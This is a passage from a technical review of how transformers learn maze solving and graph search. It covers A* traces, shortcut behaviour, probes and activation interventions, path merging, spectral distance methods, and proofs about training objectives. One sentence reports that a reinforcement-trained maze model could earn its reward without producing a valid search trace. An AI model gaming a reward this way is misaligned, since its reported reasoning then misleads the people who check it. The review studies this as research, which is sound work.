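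The A* traces were not clearly the best format. "Coordinates + description" did better on the larger maps, with responses less than a third as long. When Neuhaus and colleagues trained a model in this format on every shortest route in each map instead of one, accuracy at distances of 6 or more rose to 91 percent on the larger maps and 85 percent on the fixed-size ones. Training also lasted almost three times as long, which may explain part of the gain. Still, this format contains no search and generalised about as well as the A* traces, which suggests that these maps rarely require a search.

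### Routes that have to turn away from the goal

The revised study therefore also tests the shape of the route. For each map, Neuhaus and colleagues take all the shortest routes and find the smallest number of different directions any of them uses, and likewise the smallest number of turns. The A* model's accuracy collapses as either number grows:

| Smallest number needed | A*: training sizes | A*: larger maps, any distance | A*: always 10×10, distance 6–9 | Coordinates + description: larger maps, any distance |
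|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 directions | 88% | 48% | 18% | 22% |
| 4 directions | 52% | 17% | 1% | 2% |
| 5 turns | 46% | 11% | 9% | 2% |
| 6 turns | 23% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 7 turns | 20% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| 8 turns | 10% | 1% | 1% | 0% |

A shortest route that uses only one or two directions never moves away from the goal, so its length equals the Manhattan distance and f keeps its starting value all the way. A third direction has to be the opposite of one of the others, which makes the route at least two moves longer. A* must then explore every reachable cell with the starting f value before going back to a cell it set aside earlier, whose f is higher by two.

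The training maps seldom require this. In 902 of the 1,000, one or two directions are enough. Only 11 need four, and only one needs five or more turns. The traces also break ties in favour of the cell nearer the goal, so on an open map A* goes almost straight to the goal. In a trace that Neuhaus and colleagues print for an unseen 8×8 map, every cell the search explores after the start had been added to the list in the previous step. A model could produce such traces by always continuing from the newest cell that is closer to the goal, and would rarely have to learn how to order the rest of the list.

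The usual tests would not reveal this shortcut. One or two directions are enough to solve 1,804 of the 2,000 maps in the standard map-size tests, so a model that solved only those maps would score 90 percent. Larger maps have more cells, but at the same low density of holes, the extra cells are mostly open space.

The harder tests change the length of the route and the number of holes as well as the route's shape. Among the larger maps, the average route has 9 moves when it needs three directions, 13 when it needs four, and 17, more than any route in training, when it needs eight turns. These maps also contain 18 to 21 holes on average, while the standard larger maps should have about seven, since each cell is a hole with probability 0.1. Route length cannot fully explain the results. Judging by the distances, routes in the standard maps with distant goals are also about 9 moves long, but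 the A* model solved 74 percent of those maps and 48 percent of the three-direction maps. It also failed on almost half of the four-direction maps that were the same sizes as the training maps. Qwen3-8B, which Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned on loop-free mazes, likewise failed on most mazes with random walls.

### A thousand harder maps

Neuhaus and colleagues then continued training the A* model on 1,000 maps that need four directions. Accuracy on new maps of this kind rose from 17 to 55 percent on larger grids and from 1 to 41 percent in the fixed-size test with distant goals. Accuracy also rose from 1 to 27 percent on larger maps that need eight turns, although they had not selected the training maps by number of turns. Training on only 100 maps helped much less, and training on 10 did not help.

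So the network and the trace format can handle detours, and the training data was the main limit. As when Tong and colleagues added longer routes, the repaired model succeeds because its training now includes the difficult cases. But the A* model kept nearly all its earlier ability and improved on most of the original tests, while the "coordinates + description" model became worse on most of them. The extra detours fit the rules that the A* traces already followed, but they conflict with the other model's habit of moving towards the treasure unless a hole is in the way.

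Most of the remaining failures were plans that led into a hole. Neuhaus and colleagues scored only the final moves, so their accuracies do not show whether the search trace already contained errors.

They also repeated the main tests with three smaller and newer models from the Qwen3.5 family. A* traces again worked well, and the largest of the three, with four billion parameters, solved 89 percent of the fixed-size maps with distant goals. The most surprising result came from the two-billion-parameter model, which solved 89 percent of the larger maps with no fine-tuning. On larger maps that need four directions, it solved 42 percent, compared with 17 percent for the older 7B model after its first training on A* traces. The newer model's general training evidently helped more on awkward routes than training on 1,000 easy searches. Fine-tuning could also make a model worse. In the fixed-size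 test with distant goals, the 2B model solved 64 percent of maps without fine-tuning, 26 percent after training on "coordinates" reasoning, and 76 percent after training on A* traces.

### Do general-purpose models plan visually or search in text?

In *From Pixels to BFS*, Rodríguez Salgado (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba on 110 maze images in March and April 2026. GPT-5.5 solved 96 of the 100 mazes in the main set, GPT-5.4 solved 91, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79 and Claude Opus 4.7 at most 31. Rodríguez Salgado argues that the models copy the image into a text grid and then try out routes in words, rather than planning visually.

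Several findings support this. With reasoning switched off, GPT-5.5 solved only 15 mazes, but these included all eight that were empty or nearly empty, so it could read the images. Claude models, whose reasoning was visible, wrote out the maze row by row and tried another route when they hit a wall. Claude Sonnet 4.6 built a text grid even when the prompt forbade it. Given the correct grid as text, Sonnet solved 80 mazes, compared with 2 from images at the same reasoning effort. The same change raised Claude Opus 4.7's score from 31 to 90. Both models could therefore search, but they often misread the maze when it was given as an image.

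The evidence is weaker for the models with the highest scores, because their reasoning is hidden. Rodríguez Salgado infers that they search in text because they use many tokens and benefit from a larger reasoning budget. This shows that the models need extra computation, but the extra tokens need not write out a search, as with the filler dots in Pfau and colleagues' experiments. The visible attempts also look more like trial and error than the breadth-first search named in the paper's title.

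On ten harder 20×20 mazes, GPT-5.5 got only four right, and in three of those the correct answer was simply that no route exists. Rodríguez Salgado attributes the failures to searches that exceed the token budget, and two responses did hit the limit of 8,192 tokens. In three others, however, the model gave the correct length of the shortest route but was marked wrong because its route was not on the list of accepted answers, which holds at most 50 shortest routes per maze. Even an empty 9×9 grid has 495 shortest routes to a goal eight columns and four rows away. Some of the routes marked wrong may therefore have been correct, which would be a milder form of the problem with Maze-Hard.

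### Newer models, and separating reading from planning

These scores are already out of date. *Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, November 2026) tested newer models on 225 mazes, each shown once as an image and once as text. The grids are 6 to 10 cells wide, including the outer wall, and the shortest routes have 2 to 17 moves. A program replays each answer and accepts any route up to three times the shortest length, so the results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

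| Model | Solved from image | Solved from text |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.8% | 98.7% |
| GPT-6.1 | 89.3% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 13.8% | 48.9% |
| Random moves | 7.4% | 7.4% |

For the two leading models, images are no longer a handicap on mazes of this size. The small open model still misreads the images, mainly because it miscounts rows and columns. Printing row and column numbers beside the image raised its score from 13.8 to 38.7 percent. Zhang and colleagues then trained only the part of the model that processes images, using questions about which object is in which cell. The model then solved 67.1 percent of the mazes from images, without having trained on any mazes or plans.

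Training the same model on a solver's plans for 8,000 Sokoban levels instead lowered its success on new levels given as text from 32.4 to 18.7 percent, even though it was shown the board again after every few moves. The plans contained no search, and the model more readily made pushes that could not be undone.

Accuracy can differ greatly even between two text formats. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested smaller models that are now old in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80 to 86 percent of mazes from 5×5 to 7×7 when the prompt listed the connected cells, but 16 to 34 percent when it showed a grid of characters. Li and colleagues conclude that such models have no robust internal map. But a list of connections states which moves are legal, while the model must work that out from a character grid, so the gap may again come from difficulty reading the maze.

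*Lost in Aggregation*, by Jiang, Luo and Meng (2026), tries to separate the skills by changing only the question asked about the same maze text. GPT-4o and two other older models almost never solved loop-free 10×10 mazes in one attempt. Yet on much larger mazes, they correctly answered 30 to 75 percent of questions about single steps, such as which neighbouring cells are open. In failed attempts, 59 percent of first errors were wrong turns at junctions and 39 percent were misjudgements of which cells were open. Jiang and colleagues infer that the models have the separate skills but cannot combine them over a long route. But accumulated errors could produce much of this collapse, since a model that chose correctly at 75 percent of junctions would get through ten in a row only 6 percent of the time.

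## What is found inside transformers that solve mazes and graphs

A model's answers rarely show how it found them, because different procedures can give the same answers. Mazes with loops expose models that rely on dead-end filling, but a model that only estimates distances well might pass that test too. A written trace doesn't reliably show the procedure either, since the swapped-trace models of Valmeekam and colleagues solved mazes that their traces did not describe.

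Researchers have therefore looked inside small transformers. At every layer, a transformer has a vector of numbers, called activations, for each token. Attention heads, the parts of a layer that copy information between tokens, update these vectors. Tong and colleagues trained a probe to read the distance to the goal, and similar probes can read from these vectors whether a wall separates two cells. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, as *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) points out. To test whether the model uses it, an experimenter has to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

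### A map of the maze in one vector

Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues (2023), in *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers*, trained transformers on mazes written as a shuffled list of connected cells, followed by the start, the goal and the shortest route. The training data contained no search traces. They studied a model with 1.2 million parameters, trained only on mazes without forks, and one with 9.6 million, trained on mazes with many forks.

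The probes took their input from the last token of the prompt, just before the route begins, with one probe for each of the four sides of every cell. In the larger model, they worked best at the second layer, where they could reconstruct the walls of the whole maze from the activation vector at that one token. A 6×6 maze has 60 places where a wall can separate two cells, and the prompt lists the open ones in random order, so the network must have collected this information from all over the prompt. During training, the models' performance on new mazes improved in sudden jumps, at about the times the walls became easier to decode.

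Ivanitskiy and colleagues also found what they call an adjacency head. While the model writes a route, this head attends mostly to cells one step away through an open passage, though it gives some attention to neighbouring cells behind a wall. Such a head would help the model continue along a corridor. It would not tell the model which corridor to enter, and the models were noticeably worse at that:

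| Unseen 6×6 mazes | Smaller model, no forks | Larger model, forks but no loops | Larger model, some loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move correct | 71.5% | 86.7% | 84.4% |
| A later move correct, given the right route so far | 97.3% | 99.2% | 97.3% |
| Whole route legal | 54.3% | 84.0% | 87.1% |
| Route ends at the goal | 87.1% | 99.2% | 100% |

In a maze without forks, the only decision is which way to leave the start, and a guess is right at least half the time. The smaller model was right 71.5 percent of the time, but it followed a corridor almost perfectly once it had the first move. Both models also often reached the goal by passing through a wall.

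These results illustrate the difference between a map of which cells connect and a search procedure that uses those connections to find a path to the goal. A network with a perfect map and an adjacency head could make only legal moves in any maze and still have to guess at every fork. Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a map using probes, but they reported no interventions to show that the model used it.

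### Adding a passage that is not there

Some of the same researchers later ran the interventions missing from the earlier work, in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024). They trained two six-layer models of about 19 million parameters each, again on routes without search traces. The models encode token positions differently. "Stan" has a separate learned vector for every position, while "Terry" uses rotary encoding, which represents the distance between tokens. Stan solved 96.6 percent of new loop-free mazes and Terry solved 94.3 percent.

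In the prompt, a semicolon follows each pair of connected cells. Spies and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layer copy the two cells' coordinates to that semicolon, so its vector represents the connection. In Stan, some heads handle the cells that would be black if the maze were a chessboard, and others handle the white ones.

To find the directions in which the vectors store connections, they trained a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites each vector as a longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and reconstructs the original vector from the list. Unlike a probe, it is trained without labels. Each connection was represented by a single feature in Terry but by two in Stan, one specific to the connection and one active at semicolons in general. This may explain why earlier attempts to change a model's map along a single probe direction had failed.

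Spies and colleagues then switched individual connection features on or off at the semicolons, using 200 mazes per connection, and checked whether the model wrote the route that would be correct in the altered maze. In one example, they switched on Terry's feature for a passage between (1,2) and (1,3) that was not in the prompt. The model's route went through that passage, so its later layers do use the connection features to choose a route.

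Adding passages worked more reliably than removing them. In Stan, adding a passage had the right effect in 35 percent of cases, and removing one never did. The failed removals are not evidence that Stan doesn't use its map, because testing a removal required a prompt with one more connection than Stan had seen in training, and Stan failed on such prompts even without any intervention.

The same weakness appeared when Spies and colleagues tested their models on larger mazes. The training mazes were complete 5×5 mazes and sparser 6×6 ones, all placed on a 7×7 lattice so the models would learn the token for every cell. A complete loop-free maze has 24 connections on a 5×5 grid and 48 on a 7×7 grid, so larger mazes need longer prompts. Of all the models they trained, only those with rotary encoding could solve any mazes with more connections than the training mazes had.

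Yet Stan sometimes handled an extra connection correctly when the experimenters added it to the activations instead of the prompt. This suggests that it failed on larger mazes at least partly because it could not read the longer prompts. Nolte's models had a similar problem. They solved small mazes only when these were part of a prompt of the usual length.

The map is complete after the first of six layers. Spies and colleagues did not work out how the other five layers use it to choose a route.

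### Searching by joining sets

Saparov and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, identified a search procedure in transformers trained on graphs. The graphs have no cycles and are directed, meaning each edge can be followed in only one direction. The model reads a shuffled list of edges, a start and a goal, and outputs only the next node on a path to the goal. It writes no trace, so it has to do the whole search in its layers.

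Saparov and colleagues call the learned procedure path merging. For every vertex, the network stores a set of vertices that can be reached from it. At each layer, a vertex's token attends to a vertex at the edge of its own set and adds that vertex's set to its own. Suppose the start, vertex 1, has edges to vertices 2 and 7. One branch runs 2→3→4→5→6, where 6 is the goal, and the other runs 7→8→9→10 and ends there. The sets grow as follows:

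| | Reachable from 2 | Reachable from 4 | Reachable from 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After reading the edges | 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 7, 8 |
| After one merge | 2, 3, 4 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9 |
| After two merges | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 4, 5, 6 | 7, 8, 9, 10 |

In the second merge, vertex 2 copies vertex 4's set, which has since grown. Vertex 2's set now contains the goal and vertex 7's does not, so the next move is to vertex 2. The network can also work backwards, storing for each vertex the vertices that can reach it.

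Because all vertices merge at the same time, the reach can double at every layer, up to 2ᵏ steps after k merges. Five merges could therefore cover 32 steps. Nolte's models may join stretches of corridor in a similar way, but nobody has shown this.

The training data largely determined whether the models learned to search. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a model trained on these did poorly on longer searches. Saparov and colleagues built a balanced set in which all search depths are equally common and simple rules of thumb do not help. After training on 883 million of these examples, a six-layer model was nearly perfect on new graphs of up to 41 vertices, including graphs from the other generators. A model trained on searches of up to 12 steps could also handle 13 and 14 steps, but failed on longer searches.

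### How much path merging explains

To find the procedure, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights and recorded which changes reduced the model's confidence in its answer. They then replaced vertices in the input to see what information each important attention step relied on. They counted an example as explained if an unbroken chain of merges carried information from every vertex on the path to the token where the model gives its answer.

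On 2,000 new inputs, path merging explained almost all of the trained models' answers. The same analysis did not find path merging in an untrained network, so it does not detect merges in just any network. But the analysis discards attention steps that fit neither a merge nor a copy from a vertex connected to the start or the goal. It therefore shows that the network merges paths, but does not rule out other computations. Saparov and colleagues acknowledge that the models may use other procedures or shortcuts on some examples.

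The trained networks also merge inefficiently, often joining smaller sets than the largest available, so their reach does not double at every layer. Saparov and colleagues see no reason to expect doubling, since the models have more layers than their training graphs require. This would explain why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps cannot search much further, even though six layers of perfect merging would allow it.

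### Larger graphs and written-out search

For each graph size, Saparov and colleagues trained 14 eight-layer networks on 236 million examples, varying only the random starting weights. The share of networks that learned the task fell almost to zero as the graphs became larger. They then fixed the graph size at 31 vertices and varied the number of parameters. Larger networks reached a mediocre solution sooner, but their size had no clear effect on how much training they needed to find the correct one.

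This failure comes from training rather than a lack of capacity. The successful six-layer model handled graphs of up to 41 vertices after training on nearly four times as many examples. The experiments used small networks, and Saparov and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones would behave differently.

They next trained models to write out the search. In one version, the model received the graph and part of a depth-first trace, and had to predict the next vertex in the trace. Three layers were enough to learn this for every graph size tested, so the trace removed the need for more layers. Learning still became harder as the graphs grew. On graphs of up to 35 vertices, larger models learned from fewer examples but needed more computation in total. A second version split each step into choosing a visited vertex with an unexplored neighbour and then naming that neighbour. This version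 also became harder to learn as the graphs grew.

These results seem hard to reconcile with Lehnert and colleagues' models, which wrote long A* traces on grids with hundreds of free cells. One likely reason for the difference is that a maze is an easier graph to read. Each cell has at most four neighbours, and the model can identify them from their coordinates. In Saparov and colleagues' graphs, the model can't tell from the names of two vertices whether an edge joins them, so it has to look up every connection in the list.

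### Shortest paths without a search

A transformer can also find paths by estimating distances. In *Spectral Journey*, Cohen, Gromov and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to write shortest paths, without search traces, in connected graphs of three to ten nodes. They took the graphs from a list of about 12 million non-isomorphic graphs and tested on graphs held out of training. They found no sign of a classical shortest-path algorithm in the network.

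The first layer seems to give similar vectors to edges that are close together in the graph. In the second layer, one head attends to the edges at the current node and another to the edges at the goal. The model can then follow whichever edge at the current node is closest to an edge at the goal.

The positions resemble those from a method in spectral graph theory. It starts from the line graph, which has one node for every edge of the original graph and joins two of them if the edges share an endpoint. Its normalised Laplacian is

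L = I − D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2),

where A has a 1 for every joined pair, and D has the number of neighbours of each node on its diagonal. The eigenvectors of L with the smallest non-zero eigenvalues supply the coordinates. For a corridor of five cells, the first of these eigenvectors gives:

| Edge | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 | 4–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 1 | 0.71 | −0.71 | −1 |

Cohen and colleagues call the method Spectral Line Navigation. To go from cell 2 to cell 5, it compares the two edges at cell 2 with edge 4–5. Edge 2–3 is closer to edge 4–5 (1.71 units) than edge 1–2 is (2 units), so the next cell is 3. The method never explores a branch and then abandons it.

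In a model with four attention heads, the distances between the edge vectors had a correlation of 0.92 with those from the spectral method. Cohen and colleagues also programmed the spectral method directly, and it found a shortest path in 99.32 percent of test cases, compared with 99.42 percent for the transformer.

The close match in accuracy is weak evidence that the two methods work alike. Any two methods with these scores must both succeed in at least 98.7 percent of cases, and breadth-first search, which is always right, would succeed wherever the transformer does. The 99.32 percent score also seems to depend on choosing the number of eigenvectors separately for each graph. One was enough for about 80 percent of graphs, and for the others Cohen and colleagues had to use more before the method found a shortest path. Choosing the number this way requires already knowing the answer.

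The transformer's mistakes are more informative because they mostly occur where many paths are only slightly longer than the shortest, as expected if it uses approximate distances. Cohen and colleagues also predicted that the vectors would need at least as many numbers as a graph has edges, which is 45 for a fully connected graph of ten nodes. Networks with 64 numbers per vector learned the task, while those with 32 learned it only when the graphs had at most 25 edges. This fits the spectral account, but other ways of storing every edge separately might need as many numbers. A stronger test would be to move one edge's vector closer to the goal's, an intervention like that of Spies and colleagues.

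Transformers trained on similar tasks, and only on the answers, can learn quite different methods. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes another method, which amounts to multiplying the graph's table of connections by itself, and a competing shortcut based on how many neighbours each node has.

### Inside models trained on search traces

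None of the networks in which these researchers found a map, path merging or spectral distances was trained on search traces. Saparov and colleagues did train models on depth-first traces, but they only analysed the inner workings of the models that predict the next vertex on the path. These findings therefore show what a transformer can do in its layers, but they don't show what a model trained to imitate A* does. In such a model, researchers would want to look for the open list. They could train a probe to read from the activations which cells are open, then edit the activations so that an open cell appears closed, and see whether the model skips it.

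Among studies of trace-trained models, the clearest intervention on mazes is in *Library of Layers (LoL)*, where forcing the order of the layers determined which of five search algorithms the network carried out. The forced order is the one the router chose on average for that algorithm, so it contains no information about the particular maze. The layers must still work out each step from the maze and the trace, and how they keep track of visited cells remains unknown. An ordinary transformer can't select an algorithm this way because its layers always run in the same order.

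In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) trained a two-layer transformer on depth-first search traces. One head learned to propose unvisited neighbours and another learned to propose the way back, but Ma and Sojoudi had fixed the first layer and part of the second before training.

*Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* also measures how strongly trace-trained models rely on the history of a search instead of its current state. The models had about six million parameters and learned from solver traces for two kinds of puzzle, 3-SAT and graph colouring. The task in 3-SAT is to choose true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds, and the task in graph colouring is to colour a graph's nodes so that neighbours differ. The researchers collected pairs of searches that had reached the same state by different routes and wrote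 that state in identical tokens. The model preferred the same next action for both searches in 71 percent of 28,420 pairs for 3-SAT and 89 percent of 458 pairs for graph colouring.

Different actions are not necessarily mistakes, because a search can often continue in several valid ways. But the model depended heavily on the history. It solved 16.5 percent of 3-SAT puzzles with the history and 4.8 percent with only the current state. A second model, which learned from the same traces but could not attend to earlier steps, solved 93.4 percent from the current state alone. The traces therefore contained enough information to learn a rule based on the state, but ordinary training did not find it. For both models, an outside program worked out the consequences of each choice and wrote down the new state, so neither model carried out the whole search.

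Even when a trace-trained model represents the state of its search, changing that representation may not improve the search. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a three-million-parameter transformer on traces from a modified A* for Countdown, the number game that Gandhi and colleagues used. In this version, players may combine up to six numbers, and the trace marks each return to an earlier state.

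Probes could predict from the activations whether the target was still within reach and whether the final answer would be correct. Their predictions about the final answer were better than chance early in the trace and grew steadily more accurate. By the end, they scored a successful trace higher than a failed one about 94 percent of the time. The late accuracy is unsurprising, because by then the trace itself shows whether the search has reached the target. The early accuracy might partly reflect how easy the puzzle is.

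Nwadike and colleagues then pushed the activations in the direction that the probes associated with success. They also tried the average difference between successful and failed traces, and a direction optimised to make correct answers more likely. None of these consistently improved the model's reasoning. The model may not use this information to decide when to backtrack, or it may use it in a way that adding a single direction cannot reproduce.

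## Proofs about when training finds search and when it finds a shortcut

Proofs can cover every graph of a certain kind, whereas looking inside a network shows what one training run produced. But proofs are only possible for networks and tasks simple enough to analyse. They address three questions: whether a transformer can represent a search at all, whether training finds the weights that do so, and whether the trained network handles larger cases than those it trained on.

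By the chain rule of probability, a product of next-token probabilities can express any distribution over routes, so a next-token predictor that plans perfectly always exists. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) showed in *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* that training can fail to find such a predictor even on a very simple graph.

### Following a branch without choosing it

In a star graph, branches of equal length leave a start node, and the goal is the end of one of them. Here is an example with two branches, where the start is 4 and the goal is 5:

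```
4 → 9 → 2 → 7 → 1
4 → 6 → 8 → 3 → 5
```

The prompt gives the eight edges in random order, with the start and the goal. The answer is 4, 6, 8, 3, 5. Under teacher forcing, the model receives the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each new one. To predict 8, it only has to find the one edge that leaves 6, and the same lookup gives 3 and 5. Only the choice between 6 and 9 depends on the goal.

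A model that looks up edges and guesses the first node gets 87.5 percent of the four predictions right, and its average loss is only ln 2 / 4, or about 0.17. At test time, it picks node 9 in half of such graphs and follows legal edges to the wrong end, so its accuracy on whole routes stays at 50 percent.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, another type of sequence model, on 200,000 star graphs until the models fitted the training data perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape with d branches, accuracy was about 1/d. When the researchers supplied the first node of a random branch, the models nearly always followed that branch to its end, whether or not the goal was there.

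Once a model has learned the lookup, only the first node still provides a useful training signal. The model can find that node by working backwards from the goal, from 5 to 3, then 8, then 6. One wrong step makes the answer wrong, so a partly correct method gets no credit. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that without partial credit, learning a method of l steps from c candidate operations takes time that grows as c^l. With ten candidates, there are 1,000 combinations for three steps and a million for six. When they reversed the answers, so that the models wrote the goal first, every step became a simple lookup and the models learned the task.

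The shortcut is only part of the explanation. In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) got transformers to solve small star graphs with ordinary next-token training after minor changes to the data, such as picking the goal from anywhere on a branch or mixing branches of different lengths. Both changes leave the shortcut in place but add easier problems that use part of the same backward computation. Frydenlund concludes that models need the task broken into smaller problems in this way, although none of the methods kept working as the graphs grew.

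Mazes usually contain such smaller problems. At a fork close to the goal, the model can learn to choose by looking a few cells ahead, and forks further back require looking further. The forkless mazes of Ivanitskiy and colleagues resemble a two-branch star graph, but with goals at varying distances. Their model chose the first move better than chance but much less reliably than later moves. Lehnert and colleagues may have made learning harder for their solution-only models by excluding mazes with short routes, although long routes still include easy decisions at forks near the goal.

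The star-graph problem can also arise after a correct A* trace, because choosing the plan's first turn requires working all the way back from the goal, while choosing later turns mostly doesn't. Training a model to write the plan in reverse would show whether this problem causes the mismatches between legal searches and plans.

### Predicting more than one token

Another remedy is to train the model to predict several future tokens at once. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests this by adding extra output layers for the later tokens during training and using only the next-token output at test time. On star graphs with two five-node branches, like the example above, the accuracy of next-token training stayed at 50 percent however much data the model was trained on. Training the model to predict two tokens at once raised accuracy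 to 100 percent with 500,000 examples.

They then tested binary trees, which fork at every intermediate node and so don't offer this kind of shortcut. Next-token training improved with more data or a larger model, but multi-token training still did better in most settings, so its benefit goes beyond blocking the shortcut.

The accompanying proof concerns two branches of three nodes each. In one example, the edges are 3→7, 6→0, 7→2 and 3→6, and the prompt ends with the goal, 0, and then the start, 3. A two-layer network can find the middle node as follows:

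1. The first layer copies information from the preceding token. The final position receives the goal, 0, and the 0 in the edge 6→0 receives 6.
2. The second layer finds the goal in the list of edges and reads the 6 stored there.

The model can represent this solution under both training methods, but they push its first layer in different directions. The extra output reads directly from the first layer and is trained to predict the goal, which is always the token before the start, so the first layer learns to attend to the previous token. With next-token training, the signal passes through a second layer that is still untrained and averages over all positions. The correct middle node is never the token just before the start, so training pushes the first layer away from attending there.

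Huang and colleagues prove this for a simplified network with fixed output layers, and they train its two layers one after the other. In their setup, the second token to predict is the goal itself, whereas in a maze with a 40-move route it is another cell near the start. The proof therefore does not explain why MLM-U succeeds on mazes, although that objective also makes a model predict beyond the next token. It does show how changing the objective can help training find a solution that the network could already represent.

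### How deep a plan training can find

*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how far models can learn to look ahead without writing out intermediate steps. Each model was trained on star graphs of a single depth (the number of nodes on each branch after the start) and asked only for the first node. The paper counted a depth as learned if the model did detectably better than chance for at least one number of branches.

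A transformer with 1.6 million parameters reached a depth of three, one less than in the example above. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B reached five. GPT-5.4 reached seven with examples in the prompt and its reasoning switched off. Adding layers to the small transformer or making it wider did not help.

Fine-tuned models trained directly on depths of six, seven or eight performed at chance, yet models trained at a depth of five could solve some problems at depths up to eight. The networks could evidently represent the longer computation, but training on the harder problems alone did not teach them to perform it. When Xu and colleagues trained a model to write out the path back from the goal, it solved problems of depth 20 after 20 training updates.

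The limits of five and seven steps come from experiments that trained at a single depth, and they don't prove what transformers can do. When Saparov and colleagues trained small networks on a mix of easy and hard searches, the networks learned path merging and searched much further ahead. Maze routes also mix depths, so these limits should not carry over to mazes.

Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer also depends on easier examples. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study a one-layer linear transformer on a graph task it cannot solve without writing intermediate steps. They prove that rewarding correct answers leads the model to go through the graph one vertex at a time, and that this method extends to longer chains. But the training data must contain enough short chains, because learning becomes infeasible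 as their share approaches zero.

The theorem's assumptions do not hold for the random-wall model of Valmeekam and colleagues, which could earn its reward without a valid trace.

### The diameter bound and the choice of training mazes

A 2025 connectivity result by Ye and colleagues shows that easy examples are not enough either. Their network receives a table of a graph's edges and must predict whether a path joins each pair of nodes. They prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this for every graph of diameter up to 3^L. The diameter is the largest number of steps on a shortest path between any two connected nodes. If the weights are non-negative, the network must fail on some graph of diameter 3^L + 1.

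Each layer triples the reach. Suppose every node has a record of all nodes within r steps. Two nodes up to 2r steps apart have overlapping records, so attention can link them. If one node copies the other's record, its own record then extends to nodes up to 3r steps away. Two layers therefore reach 9 steps and three layers reach 27. Ye and colleagues found the same limits in trained networks.

Whether training finds this algorithm depends on the graphs. One part of the weights combines neighbourhoods, while the other only counts edges and predicts that well-connected nodes are joined to each other. If a connected graph has a diameter beyond the network's reach, the algorithm misses its most distant pairs, and the counting rule reduces the loss on them. On disconnected graphs, the counting rule increases the loss because it predicts paths that do not exist. According to the theory, training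 finds the algorithm if graphs within the network's reach dominate the training data and the penalty from disconnected graphs is large enough.

An experiment with an ordinary two-layer transformer supports this. After training on random 20-node graphs, it was almost perfect on similar graphs but failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate ten-node chains. These chains have a diameter of nine, which two layers should be able to handle. When trained only on graphs with a diameter of nine or less, the network generalised to the chains. Including a few graphs with larger diameters did no harm. But a one-layer network that can handle diameters up to three did not generalise to three when trained only on diameters up to two. The best training set included graphs with diameters up to the network's limit.

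For mazes, this suggests selecting training examples by route length rather than grid size, since a small winding maze can have a larger diameter than a large open one. The training set should include short routes, plenty of routes near the longest the network can handle, few longer than that, and many mazes where simple rules such as heading for the goal fail. Tong and colleagues found that adding moderately longer routes helped their model and adding very long ones hurt it, which fits this advice.

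The formula is a poor guide to the limit in a maze model. Six layers would reach 729 steps, more than any route in a loop-free maze on a 30×30 grid, yet the solution-only model of Valmeekam and colleagues failed on most new Wilson mazes. A maze model has to work out the edges from a list of tokens and then write a route, while Ye and colleagues' network receives the edges directly and gives only yes-or-no answers. Ye and colleagues' proofs about training also assume randomly generated graphs and weights that treat all nodes alike. With search traces, the limit would apply to the computation behind each token rather than to the whole search, so a long search may still be possible.

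### Learning depth-first search from traces

The theorems most relevant to maze models trained on search traces are about networks that write out the steps of a search. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that gradient descent can train a one-layer transformer to find paths in trees, including trees not seen in training. In November 2026, Ma and Sojoudi proved results for depth-first search in directed graphs, which, unlike trees, can have loops.

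They first show why one layer is not enough in practice. The prompt lists each edge as two tokens, its source and its target. To follow an edge out of the current node, the network has to find a source that matches that node and read the corresponding target. A single layer would have to bring information about the whole graph to the current position. For dense graphs with N nodes, the size of a one-layer network, measured as attention heads times width times numerical precision, must grow at least as fast as N². With two layers, a size proportional to N log N is enough. The second layer reduces the width needed, but not the number of parameters or the running time.

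In the two-layer network, the first layer copies each edge's source to its target token. In the second, the head that proposes unvisited neighbours gives a higher score than the head that proposes the way back, say 2 compared with 1, so the search turns back only when nothing new is left. Suppose the search reached node 1 from node 0, and node 1 has edges to nodes 2 and 3, which are dead ends:

| Trace so far | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 0 | Next move |
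|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 or 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 1, 3, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Extra layers allow the network to look ahead before each move. With k ≥ 3 layers, it can check whether the goal is within 1 + 2^(k−3) steps of the current node and prioritise a neighbour that leads there. That is 2 steps with three layers, 9 with six and 33 with eight. The theorem proves only that suitable weights exist. It does not guarantee that training finds them, that the route is the shortest or that the search is shorter.

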